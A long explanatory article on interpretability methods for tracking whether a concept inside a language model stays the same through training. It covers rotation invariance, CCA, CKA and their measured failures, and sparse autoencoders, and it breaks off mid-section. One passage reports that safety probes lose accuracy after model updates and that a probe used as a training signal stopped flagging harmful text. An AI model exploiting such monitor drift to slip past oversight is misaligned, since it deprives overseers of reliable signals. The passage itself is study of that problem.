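# Measuring whether a concept inside a neural network stays the same during training

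## What it means for a concept in a network to stay the same

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the function performs some task well. A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working network, so researchers can run the same sentences through an early checkpoint and a late one and compare what happens inside.

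A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "plural noun" or "French text". Researchers want to know when a network first represents a concept and whether it keeps it. To find out, they have to decide whether what they found at step 10,000 of training is the same thing they found at step 1,000. This is hard because the network's internals change throughout training and the methods for finding concepts make errors, so a measured difference between two checkpoints can come from the network, the method or both.

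### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. One can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A small language model may have 768 such dimensions, and a larger one several thousand.

Most current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information to one another through a running sum that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The sum starts as the vector that the network assigns to a token. Each layer takes in a linear transformation of the sum so far, computes something from it and adds the result back. Many studies that track concepts through training record activations from this stream.

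A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that researchers take to represent one concept. The usual hypothesis, which has not been proven, is that this pattern is a direction. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and are active with strengths f₁ and f₂, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation as f₁W₁ + f₂W₂. The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

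A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of 768 dimensions can hold more than 768 features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. In one of the 2022 experiments, a tiny network had two dimensions for five features. It kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but kept all five, spread out as a pentagon, when they were absent 90% of the time.

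Under superposition, a concept does not have its own coordinate in the activation, so researchers can't track it simply by following one coordinate from checkpoint to checkpoint. They have to extract directions first, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that learns a dictionary of units, called latents, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A latent may not correspond to a feature of the original network.

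### A rotation that leaves behaviour unchanged

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents two concepts, "plural noun" and "formal style". At checkpoint A, the directions for plural noun and formal style are p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), respectively. An input with a clear plural noun in a slightly formal passage gives the activation x = 3p + 1q = (3, 1). A later layer picks out plurality with the reading weights w = (2, 0), so its output is w·x = 2×3 + 0×1 = 6.

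Between checkpoint A and checkpoint B, training rotates the whole layer by 90 degrees, which sends every vector (a, b) to (−b, a). The plural direction is now p′ = (0, 1), the formal direction is q′ = (−1, 0), and the same input gives x′ = (−1, 3). The reading weights also rotate, to w′ = (0, 2). The output is still 0×(−1) + 2×3 = 6, and it stays the same for every other input too. Yet the cosine between the old and new plural directions is p·p′ = 0, the same as for two unrelated directions.

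This holds for a layer of any size and a rotation by any angle. For any rotation matrix R, (Rw)·(Rx) = wᵀRᵀRx = w·x, because RᵀR is the identity matrix. Stretching and shearing can also leave the model's output unchanged. The 2022 paper points out that applying any invertible matrix M to the activations and M⁻¹ to the weights that come next gives an identical model. This requires later layers to take in the activation through a linear map, as they do in the residual stream. Inside a layer that applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, a rotation would change the output.

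In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the residual stream of a real transformer. They first simplified its normalisation step so that it treated all directions alike, then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model's loss was about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error) before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

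So a network's internal representation can rotate without changing what the network does. Whether training rotates it is an empirical question, and there is evidence that training does not treat all directions alike. The same researchers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values far more often than they would in a randomly oriented stream. They suspect the cause is Adam, the standard optimisation algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. The movement that occurs in training is also not purely rotation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measured it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from activations. The accuracy of probes fitted to a network fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Undoing a rotation recovered about half of the drift, and full recovery needed a correction that also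 changed lengths and angles.

In the example, an old probe with weights w = (2, 0) gives w·x′ = −2 at checkpoint B after the network's 90-degree turn. This is the strength of formal style multiplied by −2, and it has nothing to do with plurals. If rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a share of its signal equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 0 at 90 degrees but still 0.87 at 30 degrees. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models that developers had trained from those bases. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.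 So a concept can, for practical purposes, stay where it was even when the cosine between its old and new directions is well below 1.

### Four criteria of sameness

In the example, it is natural to say that the concept stayed the same and only its direction changed. That judgement depends on a criterion for sameness, and researchers have used at least four, often without saying which one.

One criterion is that the layer keeps the same relations among inputs. A second input might have activation y = (1, 2) at checkpoint A, so its dot product with x is 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. After the rotation, y′ = (−2, 1), and its dot product with x′ is still 5. A researcher can compute these products for every pair among a few thousand inputs at each checkpoint and compare the two tables, which is the idea behind centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score for whole layers. Although rotation preserves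 the products, stretching can change them without changing the network's output. If the formal-style axis becomes ten times longer and the next layer's weights shrink to compensate, the output stays the same but the dot product of x and y rises from 5 to 203. The criterion also compares whole layers, so it doesn't show whether a single concept has stayed the same.

A stricter criterion is that the concept keeps the same direction, measured by the cosine between the old and new directions. In the example, the cosine is 0, so the concept does not meet this criterion. The comparison makes some sense within one training run, because each step changes the weights only a little and the coordinates carry over. There is no reason to expect the coordinates to correspond between two runs from different random starting points.

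A feature's firing pattern is the set of inputs on which it is active, and how strongly, regardless of geometry. In the example, the plural feature has strength 3 on the input at both checkpoints, so the pattern is unchanged. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) use this criterion in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They record each latent's activity on the same 20,000 token positions at two neighbouring checkpoints, and accept a pair of latents as the same feature only if their activities have a correlation of at least 0.5. This threshold is a choice, and a concept whose range of inputs widens gradually can meet it at every step yet end up with a very different firing pattern from the one it started with.

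Finally, a concept might count as the same if it has the same causal effect on the output. The standard test is ablation, which means removing a latent's contribution and measuring how the output changes. In the example, removing the plural component lowers the output from 6 to 0 at both checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) applies the test to grammar. After a phrase such as "the teachers near the desk", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The paper takes the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the right word, and defines a latent's effect as how much ablating the latent increases this difference. A positive effect means that the latent was helping the model prefer the right word. The result depends on the task, so a latent can lose its effect on verb agreement but keep some other role that nobody measured.

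These criteria can give different results even in the two-dimensional layer. If checkpoint A stays as it is and only the later weights change, from (2, 0) to (0, 0), the plural feature still fires on the same inputs and points in the same direction, so a probe would still find the concept. But the feature's effect on the output drops from 6 to 0, so the network no longer uses it.

A similar but less tidy pattern appears in trained models. Stecher and colleagues followed about 50 long-lived latents in each of two small language models. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the latents' firing patterns were already close to the final ones, but their directions bore almost no resemblance to the final directions. When the researchers put the step-1,000 directions back into the finished smaller model, its loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the latents (0.90 nats). A plain rotation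 would give the same result, since later layers in the finished model no longer read along the old directions, so the rise in loss is not strong evidence that the features changed. Some of the mismatch may also come from the measurement method, because the team trained a fresh sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint, and only briefly.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found a comparable split with a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder with one set of latents shared across many checkpoints. For most latents, the direction before roughly step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to the direction after it. However, a crosscoder gives each latent a single activity value per input for all checkpoints, so the unchanged firing pattern is a result of the method's design, not a finding.

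### What depends on the answer

Engineers build tools that rely on a model's internal representations. Probes monitor deployed models, steering vectors (directions added to the activations) change behaviour, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses internal features as a source of training reward. An engineer fits such a tool to one checkpoint, and if the representation then moves, the tool may pick up something else without any visible error. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for properties such as harmfulness and personal information and then updated the models. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the tests showed a fall in AUC of at least 0.05; after quantization, which only stores the weights less precisely, at most about 3% did. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually moved rather than vanished. Retraining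 recovered less in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), where a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning and the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint still fell to 0.792. Frozen probes degrade more when training uses a probe as its own signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a frozen probe that stopped flagging harmful text although the harmful and harmless cases remained separable. Steering vectors can be more durable, at least for broad traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors for personality traits, taken from checkpoints of the model Apertus-8B during pretraining, also work on the finished model and on its instruction-tuned version.

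### The public checkpoint suites

Tracking a concept requires checkpoints, and for a long time most research on how language models develop used models or checkpoints that outsiders could not obtain. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a suite of models that has since become the standard material. It has 16 models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. All models that share a version of the Pile were trained on the same data in the same order. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, for a total of roughly 300 billion. *Start Making Sense(s)*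 (2025) notes that the suite has also gained nine more training runs with different random seeds, which let researchers check whether a finding holds across runs.

The checkpoints are too widely spaced between steps 512 and 2,000. The only one in between is at step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues place the sharp turn in feature directions. Learning is also fast in this period. Bayazit and colleagues found that the one-billion-parameter Pythia model went from near chance to above 90% on subject–verb agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000.

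The BLOOM models are multilingual, so they can be used to study when a concept in one language merges with its counterpart in another, but they have few checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues count as few as eight for some of the models. Bayazit and colleagues use checkpoints of the version with about a billion parameters, from 550 million to 341 billion training tokens. OLMo's one-billion-parameter model was trained for much longer, to about 3 trillion tokens, so it is better suited to studying whether concepts last. Its accuracy on subject–verb agreement mostly levels off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations on the same sentences keep changing until the end of training, as measured by the cosine between raw activations at different checkpoints. Rotating the layer's activations together with the weights that read them would also lower that cosine, so the measure alone cannot show whether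 OLMo's representation of grammar was still being refined or only moved.

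## Scores that compare whole layers, and the tests they failed, from 2017

A layer can rotate without changing what the network does, so the first widely used tools compared whole layers instead of single coordinates. They turn the activations of two layers on the same inputs into one number, usually between 0 and 1. The layers can come from two checkpoints of one training run, two networks with different random seeds, or two depths of the same network.

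All of these scores are computed from two matrices. A researcher runs n inputs through a network and stores one layer's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron (here, one coordinate of the activation). A second matrix, Y, holds the other layer's activations on the same inputs, in the same order. The researcher then subtracts each column's mean from its entries. The scores differ mainly in their invariances, meaning the changes to X or Y that don't affect the score.

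### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats a neuron as the list of its outputs over all the inputs, so with 10,000 inputs each neuron is a vector with 10,000 entries. It treats a layer as the space of all weighted sums of its neurons' vectors. Two layers can span the same space even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) has two steps. The first finds the directions along which each layer's activations vary most and keeps just enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. The researchers regarded the rest as mostly noise. The second step, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), is a statistical method from 1936 that finds the weighted sum of X's remaining directions and the weighted sum of Y's whose values over the inputs have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then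 finds the best pair uncorrelated with the first, which gives ρ₂, and continues until the smaller layer has no dimensions left. The SVCCA score is the average of these correlations.

CCA allows any weighted sums, so multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix, which can rotate, stretch or shear them, leaves the correlations unchanged. SVCCA has this invariance only if the 99% cut keeps the same directions, since stretching an axis can move it across the cut.

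The team trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and compared every layer at many points during training with every layer at the end. Apart from the very top layers, layers closer to the input reached their final form earlier. To test whether this order could be used, the team stopped updating the lower layers one after another during training. This saved computation and, if anything, improved accuracy on new images. The result is better evidence than the score alone, because freezing the lower layers should have reduced accuracy if they had still been learning something important.

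Another of their experiments compared two networks trained from different seeds. They projected the activations of a 512-neuron layer onto the 25 directions that matched best between the networks, and accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. So the network needed only a small part of the layer's space. This is a problem for a score that averages over all the directions that remain after the cut.

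Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared a layer throughout training with its final state. They found that many of the correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They then compared an early checkpoint with one from halfway through training and picked out the 100 directions that agreed most and the 100 that agreed least. The first group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the second soon lost its correlation with other checkpoints. They concluded that a layer contains a stable signal and an unstable part that is probably noise.

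They used a weighted average instead. Each canonical direction hᵢ of the first layer gets the weight αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|, where zⱼ is the vector of neuron j. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, they computed the score as Σ αᵢρᵢ. A direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the neurons' output. In a synthetic test with 200 neurons, the researchers varied how many dimensions the two layers shared and filled the rest with weak noise. As the number of noise dimensions grew, the plain average fell sharply, while the weighted score barely changed.

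With this score, they followed recurrent language models (an older type that reads one token at a time) through training. Here too, the layers nearest the input settled first. In a deeper model, the result changed noticeably when they went back to the plain average. The networks, checkpoints and correlations were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the correlations were averaged. The order in which the layers settled is probably real, because cosine and Euclidean distance also showed it in the shallower models, though less clearly.

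Morcos and colleagues also used the weighted score to compare networks trained from different seeds. They trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, some with the true labels and some with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks differed from each other as much as they differed from the networks trained on true labels. Wider networks were also more similar to each other than narrow ones were.

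### Centered kernel alignment

One argument for making a score invariant to every invertible matrix is that the model's output may not change under such a transformation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues gave two arguments against this invariance in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

One argument against full linear invariance is a proof. Suppose a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its activations on these inputs are linearly independent. Then some invertible matrix turns them into any other linearly independent set of activations on the same number of inputs from a layer of the same width. A score with full linear invariance must therefore give the same value for all such layers, whatever they have learned. The other argument is that scale carries information, which a score invariant to stretching discards. Gradient descent learns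 first along directions with high variance, and networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance).

CKA instead compares the tables of dot products between inputs, which are XXᵀ for the first layer and YYᵀ for the second. It is the cosine between the two tables, with each treated as one long vector. For centered activations and ordinary dot products, this simplifies to

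CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator takes the dot product of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y, squares each one and adds them up. Rotating a layer does not change CKA, and neither does multiplying the whole layer by one number. Stretching a single axis does. This version is linear CKA. Others replace the dot product with another measure of closeness, such as the RBF kernel, which gives more weight to inputs that lie near each other.

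CKA is a version of CCA that weights each pair of principal components by the product of their variances. Its numerator is Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩², where uᵢ and vⱼ are the normalised principal components of X and Y, and λᵢ and μⱼ are proportional to their variances. Removing λᵢ and μⱼ leaves the sum used to calculate the mean squared canonical correlation in CCA.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores by training ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different seeds and, for each layer of one copy, finding the layer with the highest score in another. The correct match is the layer in the same position. CKA gave the correct match 99.3% of the time. SVCCA did so 9.9% or 15.1% of the time, depending on how they averaged the correlations, and the projection-weighted score 11.1%, which is roughly what guessing would give. They also point out that even a rotation can change the projection-weighted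 score, because its weights depend on the individual neurons' outputs.

This result made CKA the standard choice, but the result was less clear for transformers. When the researchers repeated the check on the 12 sublayers of a transformer encoder, every score did much better than chance, and linear CKA was not the best. The check also tests whether a score can pick out the closest match from several layers, but a researcher who compares step 10,000 with step 20,000 already knows which layers correspond and wants to know what has changed inside them.

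### A lost concept that leaves the score unchanged

Suppose that a layer at checkpoint A holds two uncorrelated concepts. The first has variance 100 over the inputs and the second has variance 1. At checkpoint B, the layer has kept the first concept exactly and lost the second. With n inputs, XᵀX is n times the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, YᵀY is 100n, and YᵀX is n times (100, 0). The n cancels, which leaves

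CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 100 / √10,001 ≈ 0.99995.

The layer has lost the second of its two concepts, but nobody would notice from the CKA score. If it had lost the first concept and kept the second, CKA would be 0.01.

CKA can also drop when the network has lost nothing, because an axis can stretch and the next layer can compensate. If both concepts start with variance 1 and the first one's variance grows to 100, CKA = (100 + 1) / (√2 × √10,001) ≈ 0.71. That is a drop of 0.29, whereas losing a concept can lower the score by only 0.00005.

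The older scores do not solve this. Suppose that, instead of vanishing, the second concept is replaced by unrelated noise with the same variance of 1. The two canonical correlations are then 1 and 0, so plain CCA, which averages them, gives 0.5. With projection weighting, their weights are 10/11 and 1/11, so the score is 0.91. CKA is 0.9999. SVCCA gives a perfect 1, because the first concept alone accounts for 100/101, or 99.01%, of the variance, so the 99% cut removes the second direction before the comparison. Only plain CCA shows the loss clearly, and it did no better than guessing in the layer-matching check.

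Variances this unequal can easily occur in a language model, because many features are active on very few inputs, as "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests. A concept that is active with strength 5 on half of all tokens has variance 6.25. If it were active with the same strength on one token in a thousand, its variance would be about 0.025, or 250 times smaller. A concept that both layers share contributes the square of its variance to CKA's numerator, so the rare concept counts about 62,500 times less than the common one. Many of the concepts that people want to track are rare in this sense.

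### Testing the scores against what representations can do

An invented example can show that a score can fail, but not that the failure matters in trained networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) looked for such failures in BERT, a transformer language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons. They wanted a score to react to changes that affect what a representation can do (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity).

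They also tested a classical measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the squared difference that remains: min ‖B − RA‖²_F over all rotations and reflections R. Like CKA, it is unaffected by rotation. The largest directions dominate it less than they dominate CKA, because it uses the singular values (the square roots of λ and μ above), while CKA uses their squares. In the example where noise replaces the second concept, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is 1% of the scale, compared with 0.01% for CKA.

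To test specificity, Ding and colleagues compared BERT models trained from different seeds. Projection-weighted CCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, giving a smaller distance between the two seventh layers than between one model's seventh layer and its own fourth or tenth layer.

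To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a probe could still tell positive from negative sentences. They counted a change as detectable once the score showed a larger distance between the original and reduced layers than between layers from two training runs with different random seeds. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance detected it at about 85% deleted and 70% accuracy, and projection-weighted CCA at about 55% deleted and 75% accuracy.

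The 97% figure depends on the choice of threshold. Two seeds can differ a lot, and someone tracking a single training run could use a stricter threshold, such as the usual difference between neighbouring checkpoints. That would make CKA look more sensitive, but it would not help with a concept in a very small direction, where the score may change less than it would with a different sample of inputs.

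The researchers then turned these tests into benchmarks. They collected a set of representations, took the most accurate one as the reference, and checked whether representations farther from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the score puts the representations in the same order as their differences in accuracy.

| What varied | What the researchers measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
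|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer depth | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on inference examples unlike the training data | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on a stress test with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
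| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on a stress test with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA has the highest correlation when layer depth varies, since depth alters the whole representation. It has the lowest when information disappears from the smaller components. On these language tasks, the Procrustes distance is best only on the antonym test, but it is never far behind. None of the scores has a high correlation in the last two rows. Models with about the same similarity scores could differ considerably in how they handled antonyms and numbers, the sort of specific abilities that matter to a researcher tracking concepts.

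Accuracy is an imperfect standard for these tests, because two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons. A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), therefore uses two kinds of ground truth. Some of its tests rely on predictions, such as one that checks whether the similarity scores for pairs of models correlate with the differences in their accuracy. Other tests ignore the outputs and use experiments designed so that the researchers know in advance which representations should be more similar. The second kind is closer to what concept tracking requires, because a network can drop or rebuild a concept with little effect on its overall accuracy.

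### Moving the score while the network stays the same

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, approached the question from the other side: they kept a network's function fixed and tried to change CKA. Their main theorem concerns a simple operation. Take a copy of the activations X, leave a subset S where it is, and shift all the other points by a distance c in one direction. If S contains a share r of the points, with r at most one half, then as c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

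r/(1 − r) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √d.

Here, d is the layer's effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of its principal components. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift, the network's output doesn't change.

The theorem also applies to a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, r/(1 − r) is about 1/10,000. If the outlier started at an average distance from the mean and the layer has 100 effective dimensions, the limit is 0.0001 × 1 × 10 = 0.001. So two sets of activations that match on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs can have a CKA of almost zero if the remaining one is far enough away.

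To test how far activations must move before CKA drops, the researchers used an image classifier's activations on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They shifted the activations for some of the pictures in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes, so one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted set with over 90% accuracy. CKA between the two sets fell quickly to nearly 0 as the distance grew. Shifting the activations for a single picture had the same effect, but only at much larger distances.

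A few inputs can dominate CKA without anyone arranging it. Davari and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that such inputs caused a block pattern in the CKA maps of large networks. Language models may be particularly vulnerable because a few coordinates of their residual stream take extreme values. If these values grow between two checkpoints, they could account for most of the change in CKA, whatever happens to everything else.

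Davari and colleagues retrained a classifier to keep its outputs while its CKA map, the table of scores between all pairs of its layers, took a shape they chose. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all layers look similar to each other, 85.4% when they made them look dissimilar, and at least 85.3% when they made the map look like a Christmas tree or a carrot. A map can evidently vary a great deal while the outputs barely change. Of the paper's results, this is the least relevant to training runs. Nobody trains a language model to distort its CKA map, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has such effects. The researchers write that some of these transformations may never occur in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together.

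Yamins and Nayebi's *Contravariance Theory* (2026) distinguishes weak alignment, where a linear map with an offset turns one layer's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where the individual units correspond except for order and rescaling. It proves that for networks that solve a hard task with no more units than they need, weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that for hard tasks, the choice of measure matters less than people think.

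Raw CKA does not fit that conclusion well. Yamins and Nayebi also show that rescaling or duplicating units can lower CKA between aligned networks, and that duplication can even drive it to zero. Suppose two layers represent the same 100 uncorrelated concepts with equal variance, but the second layer has many identical neurons for one of them. The copies have the same effect as giving that concept a larger variance. As their number grows, CKA falls towards 1/√100 = 0.1, even though both layers still represent every concept. With more concepts, the limit is closer to zero. The number of neurons is fixed within a training run, but a network can still strengthen a concept or spread it over more neurons, and CKA would register this as change.

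Noise has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are the same except that one also contains strong noise in many irrelevant dimensions. If the shared part has k dimensions and there are P data points, CKA is at most of the order of √(k/P). For 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 data points, this is 0.1.

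Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, has still more invariances, because any one-to-one relabelling leaves it unchanged. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) compares it with CKA in a study of whether networks respond predictably to transformed images. When the experiment relabelled a discrete set of outputs without merging any, mutual information correctly indicated that nothing was lost, while CKA indicated that the relation had broken down. However, Kornblith and colleagues had already rejected mutual information for comparing layers. In a network where every layer is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the information in the input, so it can't distinguish an early layer from a late one. Mutual information therefore can't show whether a network represents information in the same way, even when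 it shows that the information is still there.

### Scores that rise when inputs are few

CKA is also a biased statistical estimate. When there are few inputs and many neurons, it is high even for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed this in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, even though the matrices were unrelated.

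An approximation that they take from earlier work gives the size of the effect. For N inputs and two unrelated random layers with P₁ and P₂ neurons, CKA is about

P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N+1)P₁)(P₂² + (N+1)P₂)).

If both layers have P neurons, this is P/(P + N + 1). For 1,000 inputs, the formula gives 0.43 with 768 neurons and 0.80 with 4,096, which a reader could mistake for strong similarity. With 768 neurons and 100,000 inputs, it gives 0.008. Neurons in real networks are correlated, so a layer has fewer effective dimensions than neurons, and the bias is probably smaller than the formula suggests. But a layer's effective dimensions can also change during training, so if a study uses few inputs, its CKA curve may rise or fall partly because the bias has changed.

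The bias comes from the diagonal of the two tables, where each input is compared with itself. These entries are always positive, and with many neurons they are large compared with the rest. Debiased CKA uses an estimator that removes their influence, and its values can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with recordings of human brain activity, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Standard CKA hardly changed, so without this control a researcher could have reported an alignment that did not exist. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data, and slightly positive for correctly ordered brain scans (fMRI). For magnetic recordings (MEG), it showed no alignment even in the correct order.

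The correction had been available for years. Kornblith and colleagues described it in an updated version of their paper, and *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used an estimator that sets the diagonals to zero and works on small batches, so it doesn't need to hold all activations in memory. Yet Murphy and colleagues found that studies still reported the biased version.

Using more inputs also helps, and linear CKA needs a manageable number of them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA values for pairs of image models were stable with 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends mostly on close neighbours, needed 30,000. Canonical correlations also need enough inputs. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* reports that they are biased upward as the number of dimensions approaches the number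 of samples, which made them unsuitable for its batches of 64.

Debiasing does not make the score reflect the lost concept. The score of 0.99995 was calculated from exact variances, so it has no bias from using a limited number of inputs.

### What CKA still detects, and how researchers use it now

CKA is still good at detecting large changes in how a whole layer arranges its inputs, and independent evidence supports this. Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times deeper than its basic version, and CKA scored more than half of its layers as nearly the same as the last one. They then trained simple classifiers on each layer, and their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the extra layers were doing nothing useful. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), both CKA and SVCCA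 grouped recurrent networks by architecture. The two scores have different invariances, so their agreement makes the result less likely to be an artefact of either.

CKA also changes little when the dot products it compares change little. *AttnDiff* (2026), a method for detecting whether one language model derives from another, includes a bound on how far the score can fall. If ε is the size of the difference between the two centered tables of dot products, divided by the size of the first table, then 1 − CKA ≤ 2ε². For tables that differ by 10%, CKA is therefore at least 0.98. The paper reports small ε and high CKA for models related by further training or similar modifications, and ε near 1 and low CKA for unrelated model families. CKA's insensitivity to small changes is an advantage here, since fine-tuning should not hide a model's origin.

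The same bound shows that the score can stay near 1 when a network loses a concept. In the example with variances 100 and 1, losing the second concept changes the table by only ε ≈ 0.01, which guarantees a score of at least 0.9998. The bound guarantees a high score when ε is small but allows any score at ε = 1, so the low scores for unrelated models are an empirical finding that the bound does not imply.

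CKA remains among the most widely used measures for comparing representations, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) applies the linear version to training, following the layers of image networks as they learn. A sudden drop in CKA between two checkpoints means that the layer's large-scale geometry has changed and is worth examining more closely. A flat curve means only that the high-variance directions have kept their arrangement.

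Some newer work compares only neighbouring inputs. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why online reinforcement learning makes models forget less, defines both ordinary CKA and a variant called CKNNA, which counts a pair of inputs only if the two are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both representations. This removes the influence of distant pairs, which can dominate ordinary CKA. But the formula printed in *RL's Razor* applies the same filter to the numerator and the denominator. If fine-tuning separates two inputs that used to be neighbours, that pair drops out of the calculation instead of lowering the score. A CKNNA value computed this way therefore needs to be reported with the share of neighbouring pairs that remained neighbours after fine-tuning.

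## Matching sparse-autoencoder latents between checkpoints, from 2024

With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can look for a single concept instead of comparing whole layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on activations from small Pythia models. One latent was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing its contribution lowered the prediction of the letter "s", which often follows an apostrophe, more than any other prediction.

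A latent like this has its own direction, firing pattern and effect on the output, so a researcher can look for it again at another checkpoint.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of latent strengths z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

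z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, so x̂ is a fixed vector b_pre plus a weighted sum of decoder directions. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ|zᵢ|.

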